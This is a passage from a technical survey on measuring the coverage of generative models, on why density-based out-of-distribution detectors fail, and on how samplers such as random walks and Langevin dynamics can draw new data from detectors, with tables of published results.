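A common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a trained classifier, fits a bell curve to each set of features and computes the distance between the two curves. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, compared two GANs for MNIST with similar FIDs of 32 and 29. One drew realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew poor digits that seemed to cover all ten. They proposed replacing the single number with two. In the simplest version:

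- *Precision* is the probability that a generated sample falls in the support of the real data.
- *Recall* is the probability that a real sample falls in the support of the generator.

A generator that never draws a seven but draws the other nine digits perfectly has 100% precision, because everything it draws is a proper digit. Its recall is 90%, because one real digit in ten is a seven. A generator that draws all ten digits correctly but produces letters half the time has 50% precision and 100% recall.

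These definitions ignore frequency. If the first generator starts to draw a seven once in every 1,000 images, sevens enter its support and its recall jumps to 100%, although they are still a hundred times too rare. Sajjadi and colleagues' full definition handles this case. Let P be the real distribution and Q the generated one. Q has precision α at recall β if there is a common part μ, with remainders ν_P and ν_Q, such that

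P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

For the generator without sevens, μ can be Q, since P is 90% Q and 10% sevens. This gives precision α = 1 and recall β = 0.9. For the generator with too few sevens, full recall requires μ to be the real distribution, which is 10% sevens. Only 0.1% of Q is sevens, so μ can make up at most 1% of Q, and precision at full recall is 1%. Varying μ gives a curve of precision and recall pairs.

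Researchers more often use a single pair of precision and recall values, which they must estimate because the supports are unknown. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses a trained classifier to compute features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. It then places a ball around each real feature vector, just large enough to reach the third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated vectors that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real vectors that fall inside balls built the same way around the generated vectors. The precision estimate is in effect a nearest-neighbour out-of-distribution detector, and it relies on the same assumption that distance between features is meaningful.

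Using this method, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli despite a good FID. Real lemons look so alike that a model can miss much of their variety and still produce images that are close to the real ones on average.

They also measured *truncation*, in which users restrict the latent vectors to a region near the centre. Truncation improves the images but reduces their variety, and at maximum truncation recall falls to zero. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that the example images in papers nearly always come from truncated models. Language models have similar settings, such as top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely next pieces of text. A tester who wants unusual inputs should therefore check these settings first, although some conflict between validity and breadth is provably unavoidable in some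 cases.

### How far to trust the metrics

Several groups have since found problems with these estimates. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of metrics on artificial distributions where the correct behaviour was known. Every metric failed many of the checks. All six measures of variety failed when one broad cluster replaced two separate ones, and none reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' recall responded correctly when nine of ten clusters disappeared one by one, but not when all nine became rarer together. The generator with too few sevens has the same problem on a smaller scale.

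Outliers can also inflate the estimated recall, because a generated image far from all the others gets a very large ball, which can contain many real images that the model could never produce. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, limit how much any one image can contribute and calibrate the result, so that a score of 0.8 means the generated set does as well as one with 80% good samples. They report that their metrics also perform well on Räisä and colleagues' checks. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, show that several leading metrics capture only the extremes of the precision-recall curve, and they estimate the whole curve instead.

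These improvements should help with common kinds of omission, but probably not with the rare ones that testers worry about most. If crossed sevens make up one real digit in 100,000, a model that never draws one can still have a recall of 99.999%. Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of the metrics they tested to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms. Comparing models is safer, though the results also depend on the features and the size of the dataset.

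### Rare cases in recent models

Diffusion models have largely overcome the unstable training of GANs, but they still produce too few rare cases. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier work on both kinds of model, and adds that reweighting the training data or changing the sampling method can reduce the shortage of rare cases.

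*Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) measured Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on classes that are rare in its training data. Precision was 0.70 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and 0.75 on a collection of birds, but recall was only 0.15 and 0.14. Changes to the sampling procedure raised recall to between 0.17 and 0.19. The large gap between precision and recall suggests that the model produces plausible pictures but covers only a narrow range of the variety in these classes. Because of the problems with the metrics, a recall of 0.15 doesn't show that the model produces exactly 15% of that variety.

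Scarce data is part of the cause. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) used a version of CIFAR-100 with five training images of worms, and found that a standard diffusion model produced repetitive images of such rare classes. Some researchers have tried to reach rare regions by replacing Gaussian noise with noise that takes extreme values more often. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, doubt that this helps. In their analysis, a model with such noise starts from a more accurate approximation, but its training errors can add up over the steps and cancel the advantage, particularly when data are limited.

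The number of separate clusters in the data also affects how well a model fits it, so more data isn't always enough. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) trained diffusion models on artificial data with between 9 and 900 clusters. The fit got worse as the cluster count grew, unless the model was given the number of the cluster to generate. Specifying the cluster helps a tester who can name the rare case they want, but it doesn't help with a case they haven't thought of.

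The most detailed recent measurements concern text. *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) studied continuous diffusion language models, which work on a whole passage at once and choose words only at the last step. The largest version of one such model, ELF, used common words almost as often as people do, but the rarest words only 0.30 times as often. Increasing the model from 105 million to 652 million parameters didn't close the gap. Sometimes the model invented a word in place of a rare one, as in a fluent summary about a football club president called "Neyll".

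Yang and Pan trace the loss of rare words to the squared-error training. When several words are possible, the network predicts an average of them, which tends to end up at the most common one. To test this, they added noise to human text and measured the probability of each rare word's strongest competitor. The network lost 7% of the rare words when that probability was low and 92% when it was high. Forcing the model to keep some of the rare words it was about to lose brought their share to between 0.82 and 1.10 times the human rate. Other kinds of language model don't necessarily have this problem. GPT-2, an older autoregressive model, went from no rare words to 1.27 times the human rate when Yang and Pan changed only the rule for choosing words.

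A standard quality measure was also misleading. Researchers often score generated text by its perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model. When Yang and Pan increased the number of steps in a smaller ELF model, perplexity improved from 44.5 to 19.0, but repetition of four-word phrases rose twelvefold.

### What an omission costs a tester

Suppose a digit reader misreads every crossed seven, and one in 10,000 of the digits it is used on is a crossed seven. A tester who draws 10,000 digits from the true distribution has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the tester instead uses a generator that produces crossed sevens at 0.3 times the natural rate, as ELF does with rare words, the chance falls to 26%. The tester can make up for this by drawing more samples, but more samples won't reveal the fault if the generator never produces a crossed seven.

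The generator is also likely to miss the cases where faults are most common. Engineers often train it on the same data as the network under test, so a style with few examples is hard for both. If the training data contains almost no crossed sevens, the network may misread them and the generator may leave them out.

A tester can't detect this kind of omission from the samples alone. They would notice that ordinary sevens were missing, but only because everyone knows there are ten digits, whereas samples without crossed sevens would still look realistic and varied. Comparing the samples with real data can expose the gap only if the real data include a crossed seven, and a tester who has that image can run the network on it without using the generative model.

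## Can a generative model serve as a detector?

Most families of generative model can compute a density or a bound on one, so a trained model can serve as a detector, though not always a reliable one. An engineer could compute log p(x) for each new input and reject those below a threshold, as Bishop suggested in 1994. The rationale is that training raises the density of the training examples, and a density has to integrate to 1, so it should be low elsewhere. Experiments in 2018 showed that this method can fail even on images nobody would confuse with the training data.

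### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and computed the densities it gave to SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and tested it on MNIST digits. They measured density in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in an image, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

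| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 therefore assigns the average house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the average CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole histogram of house numbers is shifted toward higher densities, so a few odd images don't account for the gap.

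Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with an autoregressive model and a VAE, and with Glow models trained on CelebA and ImageNet. Averaging five Glow models barely changed it, and stopping training early would not have prevented it. Of the inputs they tried, images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Reversing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because detection would then fail for a Glow model trained on SVHN, which correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower densities. The model trained on CIFAR-10 also never generates anything that looks like a house number, so an explanation has to account for why its samples never fall in a region where its density is high.

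### High density with almost no probability

A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, has exactly this property. Its log density is

log p(x) = −392 log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

The average value of ‖x‖² for a sample is 784, so samples lie near radius √784 = 28. About 99.5% of them fall between radius 26 and radius 30. But the density is highest at the origin, where the log density is 392 nats (units of the natural logarithm) above its average for samples, which corresponds to a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰ in density.

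The Gaussian's density is highest at the origin, but there is very little space near it. The amount of space at radius r grows as r⁷⁸³, so the probability of a sample landing at about that radius is proportional to r⁷⁸³ · exp(−r²/2), which peaks at about r = 27.98. If the origin represents a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, yet the Gaussian almost always produces static.

The typical set consists of the points where −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H. For this Gaussian, it is a thin shell at radius 28. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that house numbers, like the origin, have high density but lie outside the typical set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation.

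The 2019 paper turns the idea into a test that rejects a batch of M inputs if

| (1/M) Σ_m (−log p(x_m)) − H | > ε

The test estimates H from the training data and sets ε from resampled validation data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With the model trained on FashionMNIST, it rejected 14% of pairs of MNIST digits and every batch of ten. The test could therefore detect that a camera has started sending the wrong kind of image, but a tester has to judge inputs one at a time.

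The test can't work when the model assigns similar densities to in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. With an autoregressive model trained on images of clothing, it rejected only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters. With Glow trained on CelebA, the log densities of CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces.

The successes are also weak evidence for the typical-set explanation. An ordinary t-test, which only compares average log densities, rejected 44% of pairs of house numbers. Another method applied the Gaussian picture directly by checking whether the flow's latent vector lay near the shell. It rejected no batches of MNIST digits under the FashionMNIST model, even with 25 digits in each. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a flow doesn't necessarily make its latent vectors Gaussian.

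A point can even lie in the typical set without looking like a sample. The vector of 784 ones has length exactly 28, so the test would classify it as perfectly typical of the standard Gaussian, but as an image it is one flat shade. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a general version of this under mild conditions. For any score computed from single inputs, there is some other distribution on which the score does no better than guessing.

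### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even knowing the density exactly would not be enough, because densities depend on the coordinates used to represent the data. For example, storing a pixel as the square of its brightness, rather than the brightness itself, changes the density of the same image.

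An invertible change of coordinates can remove or reverse the ranking of inputs by density. If x follows a continuous distribution and F(x) is the probability of drawing a value of at most x, then u = F(x) is uniform between 0 and 1. Under a standard bell curve, the value 0 has density 0.40 and the value 3 has density 0.004. In the new coordinate, they become 0.5 and 0.9987, and both have density 1. A second invertible change, z = sin²(πu/2), gives them densities of 0.64 and about 150, which reverses the original ranking.

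The same construction works in many dimensions by transforming each coordinate given the earlier ones. The typicality test then fails too, because every point of a uniform distribution has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the decision about an input should not depend on the choice of representation. Density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle.

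Their argument shows that using a density threshold requires a reason for choosing one set of coordinates over another. It doesn't explain why densities computed on ordinary pixel values are higher for house numbers than for animals. The argument also assumes that the true density is positive everywhere. A density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so if CIFAR-10's source can't produce a house number, a perfect model could reject house numbers without error.

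### Simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause in the pixel values. They approximated log p(x) by a quadratic around the average pixel values, which are similar for SVHN and CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow, the quadratic curves downwards whatever the trained weights, so SVHN, which varies less around the average, gets the higher density. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their density.

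The same experiments suggest that the problem does not come from the prior, the distribution that engineers choose for the latent vector. In the ordinary Glow model, house numbers had slightly lower prior densities than CIFAR-10 images, as desired, but the factor for how the network stretches space outweighed this difference. The simplified Glow has the same stretching factor for every image, and it still gave house numbers higher densities. The quadratic argument implies that replacing the Gaussian prior with another common choice, such as a Laplace distribution, would not help.

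Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the complexity of the image instead. In an experiment that Salehi and colleagues describe, a program started with random noise and simplified it by repeatedly averaging neighbouring pixels. The simpler images tended to have higher densities. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, add that flows mostly learn how nearby pixels relate, rather than what the image shows. Neighbouring pixels are also alike in a photograph of a house number, so it can get a high density too. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that general background statistics also strongly affect the densities of bacterial DNA sequences.

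Caterini (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, splits the average log density into two terms. For a dataset with distribution Q and a model p,

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

The first term lowers the average density when the model fits Q badly. The second depends only on the entropy of Q and gives simple, predictable data a higher average density. A dataset that the model fits badly can therefore have a high average density if its entropy is low enough.

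The bits per dimension in the table fit this account. House numbers take 2.057 bits under a model trained on them and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, so the CIFAR-10 model fits them worse, by about 1,000 bits per image. But it still assigns them higher densities than CIFAR-10 photographs, which take 3.464 bits, because house numbers are so much simpler.

### Is the model wrong, or the rule?

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation because it assumes that the true CIFAR-10 distribution gives house numbers a high density. They think it more reasonable that even infinitely many samples from CIFAR-10 would never include a house number. In that case, the true density of house numbers is zero, and the model is wrong to assign them a high one. They also object that if the two distributions did overlap, a wrong model could detect outside inputs better than a perfect one.

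A model's errors can matter greatly for density and hardly at all for anything else, so the model may still be at fault even if it generates good images and scores well on held-out data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-dimensional model made of two Gaussian clouds. One is a disc, with a spread of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other is a distant needle, with a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The needle has only a tiny share δ of the probability, but its centre is denser than the disc's whenever ε < σδ.

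Let σ = 1, δ = one millionth and ε = 10⁻⁷. The needle's centre is then ten times as dense as the disc's, although only one sample in a million comes from the needle. Removing the needle would improve the average log-likelihood of data from the disc by only about a millionth of a nat, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to remove it.

Kamkari and colleagues nevertheless reject Zhang and colleagues' view that poor fit is the cause. Their models gave higher densities to some outside data than to samples drawn from the models themselves, so the problem remains even when the "inside" data fit the model perfectly. This is good evidence that a model can give a region high density but negligible probability, but it doesn't show that the true distribution does the same. Kamkari and colleagues themselves accept that a good model can differ from the data distribution in a region of very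 small volume.

The two accounts therefore seem compatible. Most plausibly, the model makes an error that is tiny in probability but huge in density, and tends to do so on simple images because they share local patterns with the training data. The typical-set account describes the model well but probably not the real source of CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Repairing the density score

A *likelihood ratio* subtracts the log density under a second, "background" model:

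S(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

This is the logarithm of Steinwart and colleagues' h, with the background model as the reference measure, so it depends on the background model but not on the coordinates. In one version, engineers train the background model on randomly altered copies of the training data, which are meant to keep general patterns and lose the specific content. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained with altered inputs as artificial outliers fail on some datasets.

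*Complexity correction*, the repair by Serrà and colleagues, uses an image compressor in place of a second trained model:

S(x) = (1/D) log₂ p(x) + L(x)

L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension. Suppose a photograph of a dog takes 3.5 bits under the model and 6 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 4. The dog scores 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 and the house number 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, so the order is now correct. Serrà and colleagues interpret the score as a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity also strongly affects diffusion likelihoods and proposes a corrected ratio for them.

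Kamkari and colleagues add a second measurement, *local intrinsic dimension* (LID). This is the number of directions in which the model lets data vary near x. In their example it is 2 at the centre of the disc and 1 at the centre of the needle. For a flow, the matrix of derivatives J describes how the image responds to small changes in the latent vector. The singular values of J measure the response in separate directions, so counting the large ones estimates the dimension:

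LID(x) = number of singular values of J above τ

The detector accepts x only if both the log-density log p(x) and the local intrinsic dimension LID(x) exceed their thresholds. Under the model trained on clothing images, MNIST digits have high density but low LID, so the detector rejects them.

Kamkari and colleagues tested the methods on the same trained flow and the same diffusion model. Each heading gives the training data first and the outside data second. The figures are AUROCs.

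| Method | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: density alone | 7.3% | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 66.6% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% |
| Flow: complexity correction | 93.9% | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Flow: density and LID | 95.1% | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% |
| Diffusion: density alone | 24.0% | 6.4% | 36.0% | 99.6% |
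| Diffusion: reconstruction | 97.0% | 87.6% | 63.0% | 98.4% |
| Diffusion: density and LID | 91.2% | 94.4% | 64.8% | 99.6% |

Complexity correction fixes most of the well-known failures but worsens detection for SVHN against CIFAR-10, which density alone handled well. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports an even clearer example, in which a VAE was trained on FashionMNIST. Density alone separated clothing from random noise perfectly, but complexity correction reduced the AUROC to 49.0%. Noise barely compresses, so L(x) is large and cancels the low density. Researchers developed these repairs on cases where the outside images were too simple, and the repairs partly rely on new outside images being too simple as well.

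The method with two thresholds avoids this because it can only add rejections to those of the density threshold. However, its AUROC somewhat overstates how well it would work in practice. For each rate of false alarms, Kamkari and colleagues count the best result that any pair of thresholds achieves on the outside data. An engineer would have to choose both thresholds without seeing that data.

### Scores that need no density

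Some detectors ask a generative model to reproduce the input and measure how well it does. For a VAE, the *reconstruction probability* encodes x, draws several latent vectors z₁, …, z_L from q(z|x), and averages the log probability of getting x back:

S(x) = (1/L) Σ_l log p(x | z_l)

Scoring an image only by its reconstruction error leaves out the part of the VAE's bound that compares the latent vectors with the prior. Researchers hope that a decoder trained on digits will redraw a digit well and a letter badly, but a flexible decoder may also redraw simple images from outside the training distribution well. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment by Škvára and colleagues in which this kind of score worked well only when the researchers could tune the VAE with known outliers.

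A diffusion model can do something similar by adding noise to the input and then removing it. An input from the training distribution should come back nearly unchanged, while an outside input should come back looking more like the training data. The score is minus the distance between the original and the result. With too little noise, the model returns almost any input intact, and with too much it replaces even an ordinary seven with a different digit.

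The measure of distance between an input and its reconstruction also matters. In Kamkari and colleagues' comparison, reconstruction did about as well as their own method, but it used a separate pretrained network to measure how similar the two images look. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) instead compares the images using features and logits from the classifier that the detector is meant to protect. This method focuses on differences that affect the classifier's response, and may miss others that make the input invalid.

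Reconstruction can give a person a more useful reason for a rejection than a score alone. If a diffusion model trained without crossed sevens is given one, it might return the seven without its bar, and the difference between the two images would show what was unusual.

### Generated images in place of the training data

*DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) uses a generative model to supply examples for a separate detector, surprise adequacy, rather than to judge inputs. Surprise adequacy is a score that testers use to find inputs on which a network is likely to fail. Computing it normally requires the training data, which may be private or under copyright.

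The version they use runs each training image through the network under test and records the activations a(x) of a late layer. It then estimates their density by placing a small Gaussian bump K around each of the n recorded vectors:

surprise(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σ_i K(a(x) − a(x_i)) ]

An input is surprising if few training images produce similar activations. DANDI replaces the training images with pictures that Stable Diffusion generates from prompts such as "A real image of a truck", using different random seeds to vary the pictures.

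Kim and Yoo tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on 15 classes of an ImageNet classifier. DANDI's ranking of test images agreed closely with the ranking based on the real training data, with rank correlations of 0.881 for CIFAR-10 and 0.852 for ImageNet, where 1 means identical order. DANDI was also as effective as the real training data for picking out inputs that exposed deliberately damaged copies of the classifiers.

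The raw scores often covered different ranges, and the distributions matched well only after rescaling. A tester can therefore use DANDI to decide which inputs to look at first, but a rejection threshold set with real training data may not work for DANDI's scores. The worst match in CIFAR-10 was for trucks, possibly because the generated pictures included pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from that class but the prompt did not.

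The generated images were also easier to classify than real ones. On the food classes, the ImageNet classifier correctly classified 91.9% of the generated images and 79.1% of the test images. Kim and Yoo reasonably take the high accuracy as a sign that the images are suitable, but it could also mean that the generator favours ordinary examples and leaves out unusual ones. If so, DANDI would overstate how surprising the unusual training images are. Because DANDI measures surprise through the network's own features, it also shares the weakness that Li and colleagues found in distance methods.

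### Which methods work best, and where they fail

In Kamkari and colleagues' comparison, the best methods built on ordinary generative models combined density with intrinsic dimension or used diffusion reconstruction, but neither approach was best on every pair of datasets. More recently, *Zero Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, 2025) used large pretrained generative models and reported near-perfect results on some benchmarks but "notable headroom" on others.

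Some of the remaining failures are on datasets that look easy for a person to tell apart. None of the flow or diffusion methods in the table separated CIFAR-10 photographs from celebrity faces with an AUROC above 65.5%. A normalized autoencoder, designed for detection with somewhat lower sample quality as a result, reached 88.7%. It was also the best method on FashionMNIST against MNIST, at 99.5%, though not on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. An engineer who wants both a good detector and a good generator may therefore do better with separate models.

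Out-of-distribution data that resemble the training data are even harder to detect. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes. The typicality test rejected only about 20% of the CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

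## Can a detector be used to generate new data?

The simplest way to get new data from a detector is to generate random inputs and keep those it accepts. This works well on the ring from the first section. The ring fills about 3.9% of the surrounding square, so about one random point in 25 lands on it. The accepted points also follow the data distribution, because the data are uniform on the ring.

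### Guessing and checking in many dimensions

Suppose each data point consists of ten independent points, each on its own ring, which gives it 20 coordinates. The detector accepts an input only if all ten points lie on their rings. The program now needs about 10¹⁴ guesses, which would take more than a day at a billion guesses per second. With 392 rings, a data point has 784 coordinates, as many as an MNIST image has pixels, and the number of guesses rises to about 10⁵⁵¹.

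Yet this distribution is very simple. Anyone who knows that the rings are independent can find a point on each ring separately, which takes about 392 × 25, or 10,000, guesses in total. A detector that only accepts or rejects whole inputs doesn't reveal that the rings are independent, because it rejects an input with 391 correct points just as it rejects static.

Starting with one accepted input would make generating new data much easier. If a program also had a list of which coordinates belong together, it could keep 391 of that input's points fixed and guess the remaining one until the detector accepts, then do the same for each of the others. After about 10,000 guesses, it would have a completely new sample.

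According to *Volume of a convex body*, guessing works badly even in the tightest possible box around a convex body, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points and so has no hole like the ring's. A ball in 10 dimensions fills about 1/400 of its box, and a ball in 784 dimensions fills about one part in 10⁸⁸⁹.

### Climbing the score

A detector's score can guide the search. If the score were the number of points on their rings, a program could change one point at a time and keep every change that raised the score. If the detector is a neural network, a program can also compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and adjust all the pixels at once.

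*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the classic demonstration that such a search can end at inputs the network wrongly accepts. The score was a classifier's confidence, and the search was an evolutionary algorithm that randomly altered images and kept whichever had the highest confidence for each class. With an MNIST classifier that misread only 0.94% of test digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

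ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm altered individual pixels, median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. When it altered small programs that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images were unrecognisable but had some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

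Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier may assign a class a much larger region of the input space than its training examples occupy. The 392 rings show how large the mismatch could be. Suppose a detector accepts every genuine input and wrongly accepts one in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the rest. No test on random inputs would reveal the mistake, but only about one in 10⁵¹ of the inputs it accepts would be genuine. So a detector with a very low error rate can still be useless as a target for a search.

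An obvious fix is to train the network on the fooling images as an extra class. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this didn't help, even though the extra class grew to a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when the retrained network was given 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern-drawing program, it put 45 of them into the extra class too. It had apparently learned the program's style, much as Lee and Kang's detector learned to recognise particular datasets.

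These networks are old, and later work shows that the outcome depends on how the network is trained. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) started from noise and searched for images that a classifier would label "car" with more than 90% confidence. An ordinary classifier produced images that still looked like noise. One trained to resist small adversarial changes produced images with some structure, but they were unrealistic. One trained as both a classifier and a generative model produced images with recognisable car features. Optimising against a score can therefore produce something useful, but good results on ordinary detection benchmarks don't show that it will.

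Even if a detector's score tracked the data density perfectly, repeatedly changing an input to raise its score would move it toward a peak of the density. For the 784-dimensional Gaussian from the previous section, that peak is the origin, which is far from nearly all samples.

### Walking inside the accepted region

A random walk avoids the problem of peaks because it doesn't try to maximise anything. *Oracle-based Uniform Sampling from Convex Bodies* (2025) describes a simple version, called the ball walk. The program starts at an accepted point and picks a random point in a small ball around it. If the detector accepts the new point, the program moves there. Otherwise it stays where it is for that step. Short steps are much more likely to be accepted than guesses from the whole box.

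*A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 2009; first published in 1989) gave the first proof that such a method can work efficiently in many dimensions. The algorithm is given a yes-or-no membership test for a convex body, a ball inside the body and a larger ball around it. It divides space into small cubes and walks randomly between neighbouring cubes that meet a slightly enlarged copy of the body. Each move is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run the walk visits each of these cubes equally often.

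The hard part was to prove that "the long run" isn't too long. The proof uses the *conductance* Φ of the walk. For any set of cubes that holds at most half the total probability, we can ask how likely a walk at a random place in the set is to leave it on the next step. Φ is the smallest such probability over all these sets. After t steps, the probability of being in any given cube differs from its long-run value by at most

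(1 − Φ²/2)ᵗ

A convex body has no narrow neck where a walk could get stuck, so Φ can't be too small. Dyer and colleagues' bound requires more than 10¹⁷n¹⁹ steps in n dimensions, which is polynomial but far too many to run in practice. They conjectured that the bound could be improved, and it since has been. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites a method that needs about n³·⁵ membership tests for the first random point, apart from logarithmic factors. For n = 784, n³·⁵ is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰, compared with the 10⁸⁸⁹ guesses needed to hit the ball in its box.

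The starting point also matters. If the ball walk starts exactly at the corner of a 784-dimensional cube, only one in 2⁷⁸⁴ of its proposed steps lands inside. *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* (2022) notes that a different walk, hit-and-run, mixes rapidly from any interior point. Hit-and-run picks a random line through the current point and jumps to a random point on the part of that line inside the body. According to *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d³ membership queries* (2024), almost all of these algorithms first spend time generating a "warm start", a point drawn from roughly the target distribution, and then sample faster from there.

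These walks fail when the accepted region consists of two islands separated by a gap wider than a step, because Φ is then 0 and the walk never leaves the island where it started. Longer steps could cross the gap, but in many dimensions they would almost always land outside both islands. A narrow bridge between the islands helps little. If Φ is one millionth, the bound takes about 2 × 10¹² steps to fall from 1 to 0.37. *The Geometry of Efficient Nonconvex Sampling* (2026) notes that sampling from nonconvex sets is intractable in the worst case, though many reasonable nonconvex shapes should be manageable. It identifies *isoperimetry*, roughly the absence of bottlenecks, as the crucial ingredient.

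The set of realistic digit images is not convex in pixel space. Averaging a zero and a seven, or two sevens in different positions, produces two superimposed digits that nobody would write. A tester could start a separate walk from each training image, which would reach many separate regions of valid images but miss any region without a training image. The walks could also enter regions that the detector wrongly accepts. And because a membership test contains no information about frequency, even a perfect walk would produce crossed sevens in proportion to the space they occupy, rather than how often people write them.

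### Energy-based models

An energy-based model combines the gradient with random steps. It assigns each input an energy E(x), which is lower for more probable inputs, and defines the density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. It is usually impossible to compute, but it disappears from the gradient of log p(x), which is −∇E(x). *Langevin dynamics* uses this gradient to draw samples. From a starting point x₀, it repeats

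x_{i+1} = x_i − (η/2) ∇E(x_i) + ε_i

where η is the step size and ε_i is fresh Gaussian noise with variance η in every coordinate. The gradient pulls the point towards higher density, and the noise keeps it from settling on a peak. For the standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, each step multiplies x by 1 − η/2 and adds noise. Without the noise, x shrinks to the origin. With the noise and a step size of 0.01, the two effects balance near radius 28, where the samples should be.

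Grathwohl and colleagues take the energy score from the second section, computed from a classifier's logits ℓ_k, and reverse its sign:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k(x))

Any classifier with logits therefore defines an energy-based model without any change to its architecture. An ordinary classifier would make a poor one, though, because its training never controls the energy away from the data. The researchers' joint energy model (JEM) adds this control. For parameters θ, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

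∂ log p(x)/∂θ = E_{x′∼p}[∂E(x′)/∂θ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ

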